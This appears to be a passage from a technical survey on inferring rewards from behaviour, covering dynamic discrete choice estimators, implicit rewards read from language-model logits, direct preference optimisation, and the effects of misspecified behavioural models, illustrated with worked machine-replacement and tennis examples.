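Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward. They use the logits as Q and add up the resulting token rewards over an answer. They accept that this cannot recover the true token rewards, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability, the predicted chance that one answer beats another is off by at most εH/2, where H is the number of tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, the bound is informative only if every token probability, in every possible text, is within about 2 per cent of the true value.

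In practice the reward did better than that suggests. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers where guessing would be right half the time, the reward computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's logits was higher for the better answer in 70.2 per cent of cases. The best of four models trained on preference data scored 70.1 per cent, and asking Qwen to judge the answers gave 64.6 per cent at most. The logit reward scored 91 per cent on safety and 85 per cent on chat, but only 57 per cent on mathematics and 53 per cent on code. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preference comparisons, so its score doesn't show what next-token prediction can achieve alone.

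The test also departed from the theory by weighting each token 0.93 times as much as the one before, down to a minimum weight of 0.03. With unequal weights the V terms don't cancel, so the ranking of answers can depend on values that training leaves arbitrary. In the three-token example, a factor of 0.95 would turn the two equal totals of 1.70 into 1.40 and 1.56. Li, Vu and colleagues found that their own method worked best without any discounting.

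Li, Xu and colleagues then trained a mathematics model on its own reward. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent, although it saw no correct answers or human judgements in this training. A simple explanation is that the training concentrates the model on answers it already considers likely. If the reward is undiscounted and the only penalty, with a weight of 0.01, is for departing from the original model, the optimal model raises the original probability of every text to the power of 101 and rescales. This helps when the most probable answer is right more often than a random draw, and otherwise makes the model more confident in its mistakes. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

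### Whose reward is it?

A language model learns from many authors with different aims, so its probabilities have the same problem as the pooled record of two kinds of machine owner. Suppose half the authors give answer A 84 per cent of the time, answer B 1 per cent and a compromise C 15 per cent, while the other half do the same with A and B exchanged. The model gives A a probability of 42.5 per cent and C 15 per cent, so the inferred reward for A is 1.04 units higher than for C. Yet if we infer each group's reward separately and average the two, the reward for C is 0.49 units higher than for A. Averaging is only one way to combine people's preferences, but the pooled probabilities don't show that the two groups had different preferences.

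Economists separate hidden types by following the same people over time, but training texts seldom show which documents share an author. A language model can still use clues in the text so far to shift its later predictions towards one kind of author, so the reward depends on the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues measured this with instructions for four fields. With academic instructions, the reward was higher for the preferred answer in 77 per cent of academic pairs. With entertainment instructions, this fell to 30 per cent. They present this as a strength, since a user can choose the standard of judgement by changing the prompt. But if an analyst is trying to find out what people want, the answer depends on an instruction the analyst wrote.

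### Likely and correct

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *LC-ERD* that a reward from logits favours reasoning that looks typical over reasoning that is valid. When they used this reward as a baseline with a 72-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.2 to 53.9 per cent. Their own method reached 65.2 per cent. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check on the final result, and rewards the model for staying close to the consensus among them.

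The comparison only partly supports the objection, because the check uses information that the logit reward doesn't have. The correction is also a form of reward shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged if the consensus term were a fixed function of the state. Any benefit from the correction must therefore come from easier learning or from the term changing as the model changes. Without the correction, the score was 58.4 per cent, so about 40 per cent of the gain over the logit reward came from other parts of the method.

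*rePIRL* (2026) uses expert solutions and the model's own attempts to train a separate network that scores tokens, instead of reading the reward from logits. The algorithm alternates between updating this network and updating the policy, so it brings back part of the loop that conditional choice probability methods were meant to avoid.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a similar inversion but learns from people's choices between two answers. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and π_ref the model before training. Suppose the ideal model maximises the average reward r(x,y) minus κ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref. The calculation that gave the softmax rule now gives

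π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward,

r(x,y) = κ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + κ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, but Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The method assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))), which is the softmax rule for two options. Substituting the formula for r expresses this probability in terms of π alone, and training adjusts π to make the recorded preferences likely. As in Hotz and Miller's inversion, log-probabilities replace reward differences, so there is no planning problem to solve.

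For example, with κ = 0.1, a model that predicts a 90 per cent preference for one answer must have raised the odds between the two answers by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Spread over 200 tokens, that is an increase of about 12 per cent per token.

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with frequencies, because a person can prefer an answer that few people would write. The reward still reflects the preferences of whoever made the comparisons, and it still depends on the probabilities of particular words.

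### How implicit rewards generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how much this dependence on words matters. They compared the implicit reward, κ log(π/π_ref), with an explicit one, a number that an added output computes from the same network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. They trained both on the same comparisons with the same loss.

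In a controlled test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the implicit reward ranked the new wordings nearly backwards.

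Razin and colleagues explain this by following a single training step. For an explicit reward, the step raises the score of any answer whose internal representation resembles that of the preferred answer, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. An answer's implicit reward can rise only if the probability of its particular tokens rises. Probabilities sum to one, so making "yes" more likely tends to make "sure" less likely in the same place. Lowering the probability of a rejected word can likewise raise the probability of its synonyms. For one-token answers and fixed representations, they prove that training never enables an implicit reward to distinguish between answers that were absent from the training data.

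The pattern was less extreme with realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
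| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better than the explicit one when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. They did rule out another explanation for its weaknesses, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must also be able to write good answers. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, although the model that supplied the implicit reward couldn't produce a single valid route.

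These experiments trained rewards on comparisons, so they don't directly test a reward read from next-token prediction. A language model's training text includes far more wordings than four ways of agreeing, so the model's reward may be less sensitive to paraphrase. But that reward is also a sum of token log-probabilities, so two answers with the same meaning will get the same reward only if people write them equally often.

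## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

The methods described so far assume that a person has accurate expectations, discounts the future at a constant rate, receives Gumbel taste shocks that don't persist over time, and takes the best action. People may violate any of these assumptions in ways that can't be detected from the recorded data.

In the two-state machine example, the owner replaces 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones. With β = 0.9, the usual analysis gives θ₁ = 1.792 for wear and θ₂ = 3.445 for replacement. Each of the other owners in the table breaks one assumption and has different costs, but replaces machines at exactly the same rates.

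| Owner | True θ₁ | True θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model assumes | 1.792 | 3.445 |
| Has normal shocks of the same variance | 1.865 | 3.615 |
| Gives everything after the current period an extra weight of 0.7 | 1.792 | 3.005 |
| Wrongly thinks a new machine he keeps has an even chance of staying new | 1.168 | 2.821 |
| Makes one decision in ten by tossing a coin, and doesn't plan for this | 2.381 | 4.585 |

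For all five owners, the two-step estimator and full inverse planning both return 1.792 and 3.445, because two costs can fit two frequencies exactly.

Getting the shape of the shocks wrong does little harm here because neither action is very rare. Both estimated costs are only 4 or 5 per cent too low. Shocks that last can do more harm. The earlier example of two hidden kinds of owner is the extreme case, where the difference never goes away and the estimated cost of wear came out negative. With shorter-lived shocks, the error can go either way. Unrepaired faults may build up in engines with high mileage, making mileage look more costly than it is, but the soundest engines also survive longest, making it look less costly. Rawat and Rust point to Bayesian simulation methods from 2009 that can relax both assumptions about the shocks by drawing them at random along with the other unknowns.

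The third owner is present-biased, so he puts off a cost that falls today. The analyst wrongly attributes the delay to a replacement cost 15 per cent higher than the true one. The coin-tossing owner seems to care less about costs than he does, so both estimates are 25 per cent too low.

For the owner with the wrong belief, the estimates are 53 per cent too high for wear and 22 per cent too high for replacement. If he were told the truth about new machines, he would start replacing 12 per cent of new ones and 31 per cent of old ones. The analyst would predict no change, because the analyst assumes the owner already knows the truth.

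### Are two-step methods more robust?

Two-step methods should arguably cope better with people who do not always choose optimally. Full inverse planning assumes that a person will behave optimally at every future date, whereas the two-step estimator takes later behaviour from the observed data, whether or not it was optimal.

The two-step estimator assumes less than full inverse planning when it explains a single choice, but the analyst usually applies it to every choice. If every choice is the best response to what the person will actually do later, changing a single action cannot improve the policy. With one decision-maker and constant discounting, such a policy is optimal. The two methods therefore make different assumptions only when the analyst fits the reward to some choices and takes the rest as given.

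Suppose the owner decides whether to replace new machines, but an inspector replaces 80 per cent of old ones at random. The owner knows this and, with the usual costs of 1.792 and 3.445, responds by replacing 15.1 per cent of new machines. An analyst knows θ₁ from the accounts and estimates θ₂ from the owner's decisions alone.

| Method | Estimate of θ₂ |
|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 2.84 |
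| Two-step, usual −log π correction | 2.99 |
| Two-step, no correction for the inspector's choices | 3.445 |
| True value | 3.445 |

Full inverse planning misestimates the cost because it assumes that the owner will decide about old machines himself. The two-step estimator uses the inspector's actual replacement rate, but about three quarters of the error remains because the −log π correction treats every later choice as a softmax choice made in response to favourable shocks. The inspector ignores the shocks, so on average they add nothing to the value of his choices. An analyst who knew this could recover the true cost by leaving out the correction, but choice frequencies don't show why someone's behaviour varies. If the inspector replaced every old machine, the correction would be zero and the ordinary two-step estimate would be exact.

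### Does iteration help?

Bugni and Ura (2016) prove in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Problems under Local Misspecification* that when the model is only slightly wrong, the number of NPL passes makes no difference to the estimate in large samples. More passes therefore don't make the estimate worse in this case, even though each one moves the two-step estimate closer to full inverse planning.

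As a mathematical device, the proof assumes that the model's error shrinks, at any speed, as the sample grows. If the error stayed fixed, different estimators would generally settle on different wrong values, and it would be hard to say which is better. Because the error shrinks, they all approach the true parameters, and researchers can compare their biases along the way. The error can come from a wrong reward formula, a small share of people of another type, or small departures from optimal choice. In each case, the estimate's large-sample bias and variance are the same for any fixed number of passes.

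The zero-Jacobian property again explains this, since it is a property of the model and holds whether or not the model is true. Two-step methods therefore gain almost no robustness when behaviour departs only slightly from the model. The two methods gave visibly different answers for the inspector because the inspector's behaviour was far from optimal.

Bugni and Ura tested this on simulated bus records with 20 mileage levels and β = 0.9999. The analyst assumes that the operating cost is θ₁ times the mileage level, but the real cost also contains a squared term. The true θ₁ is 0.05. The table shows the average error in θ₁ as a percentage of its true value, calculated from their results for 1,000 observations.

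| Cost omitted at the highest mileage, relative to the linear part | One pass | Two passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 32% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| 100% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

These errors depend partly on how they are defined, because a straight line is used to approximate a curve. In the middle row, the fitted line gives a cost of 1.31 at the highest mileage, where the true total is 1.32, but it is less accurate in the middle of the range.

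Bugni and Ura's advice to stop after one pass is too strong for small samples. They recommend it because more passes take time and cannot correct a wrong model. But with 200 observations and the kind of model error shown in the middle row, the second pass lowered the average error from 74 to 66 per cent. With a correct model, it lowered the average error from 8 to 1 per cent. The reduction is about 7 points in both cases, which suggests that the second pass removes first-stage sampling error but not the error that comes from the model.

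The theorem covers any fixed number of passes but not the limit of infinitely many, where NPL matches full inverse planning if it converges. In the simulations, nothing changed between the third pass and the tenth, so the result seems unlikely to be different in the limit.

### Present-biased people

If the analyst suspects that people depart from the model in a particular way, a better remedy is to include that behaviour in the model. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) extends Hotz and Miller's approach to people who are present-biased and may not realise it.

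Let b be the extra weight, below 1, that a present-biased person gives to everything after the current period. Today's choice then depends on

r(s,a) + bβ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

V contains no b, because the person today trades off two future periods using only β. But when those periods arrive, b applies again, so the person will not carry out the plan that looks best today.

A person who foresees this is hard to handle with full inverse planning, because the analyst has to solve a game between the person's present and future selves, which can have more than one solution. The two-step estimator needs only a small change, because the recorded frequencies already show what the later selves do. The analyst computes the discounted totals F_k and E as before and multiplies their contribution to today's choice by b.

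A naive person expects to stop being present-biased tomorrow. The future behaviour he expects never appears in any record, so the analyst has to solve for it. Each period, a naive machine owner with b = 0.7 replaces the usual 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones, but expects to replace 14 and 48 per cent from the next period on. His replacement cost is 3.000, compared with 3.005 for an owner who foresees his own bias and 3.445 for an owner with no bias. All three fit the record perfectly, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

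Fang and Wang try to separate present bias from naivety and from the reward by using variables that change a person's future without changing the current payoff, the same kind of evidence that can reveal β. They applied the method to women's decisions about mammograms, where the discomfort comes now and the benefit later, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety. In a 2020 comment, Abbring and Daljord objected that Fang and Wang's general proof of identification fails because its definition of "generic" identification allows models that are not identified anywhere. Without that proof, there is no general assurance that such data can separate the three, though the mammogram estimates could still be right.

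### Mistaken beliefs

Choices depend on both beliefs and rewards, so an analyst must know the reward to infer beliefs from choices. In professional tennis, the reward is nearly known. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server wants only to win the service game. The server aims to the receiver's left, right or body, and the unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely each serve is to land in and, if it does, how likely the server is to win the point.

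Anderson and colleagues estimated how often the server chose each direction, and how often each choice succeeded, for ten pairings of elite tennis players. From these they computed the server's chance of winning the game with the recorded policy, which is policy valuation with a known reward. They then computed the best policy, holding the success rates fixed. With that policy, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to 92 per cent. Some of the gain would disappear as the receiver eventually noticed the change and adapted, but there should be no gain at all if both players were already choosing optimally with accurate beliefs.

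To estimate the servers' beliefs, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models by maximum likelihood, solving the server's planning problem for each candidate set of beliefs. This is full inverse planning, used to infer beliefs instead of rewards. If the server plans for the whole game, the beliefs that best explain his serves are usually too pessimistic. For Nadal serving to Federer, they imply a 64 per cent chance of winning the game, but he actually won 79 per cent of those games.

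That model fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. A model of a server who looks no further than the current point fitted best for four, and a model of one who considers only the current serve fitted best for three. For the other two, a flexible description of the serves fitted better than all three models. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is wrong beliefs, not an inability to optimise. An analyst who had assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward would have had to conclude that some of the world's best players wanted something other than to win. However, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes the server looks, much as Zurcher's inferred costs depended on β.

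Few problems have a reward as clear as winning a game. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. In one exception they describe, William Hoiles and colleagues (2020) study YouTube comments, assuming that attention takes effort and inferring that effort together with the reward.

### How wrong can the inferred reward be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which modelling errors are harmless whatever the true reward is. It covers three standard models of behaviour: always choosing optimally, a softmax of ordinary Q-values, and maximum causal entropy. An error counts as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks policies as the true reward does. Under the last two models, a wrong assumption about how random people are is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by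 a constant. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities are not harmless under any of the three models.

The trouble comes from the family of equivalent rewards. Its members differ by terms of the form β E[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s), which cancel over time only if β is the person's true discount factor. If the true one is β′, what remains, apart from a constant, is

(β − β′)[h(s₁) + β′h(s₂) + β′²h(s₃) + …],

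which depends on the states the person visits. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.90 and the truth is 0.91. With h equal to 1,000 for a new machine and 0 for an old one, the leftover is a penalty of 10 units for every later period with a new machine. With −1,000 it is a bonus of 10. The analyst regards these two rewards as equivalent, yet under the true discount factor they favour opposite policies.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one. This is because two opposite rewards can fit the same behavior, and no single inferred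 reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

The bound describes the worst case for an analyst who puts no restriction on the reward. A reward formula or an anchor action rules out the enormous values of h that the worst case requires, though the restriction has to be correct. With the machine's usual two-cost formula, moving β from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the inferred replacement cost from 3.445 to 3.459.

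The 2024 paper also shows that small disturbances in the choice probabilities can lead to large errors in any model where those probabilities vary smoothly with the reward. Somebody who slightly prefers one of two actions may take it 50.5 per cent of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference may take it 49.5 per cent of the time. A disturbance of one percentage point makes the first person look like the second, and the measure counts this as the largest possible error because it ignores how strong the preferences are. The mistake does little harm to people who barely care which action is taken, but it matters more if someone later uses the inferred reward to train a machine that pursues weak preferences as forcefully as strong ones.
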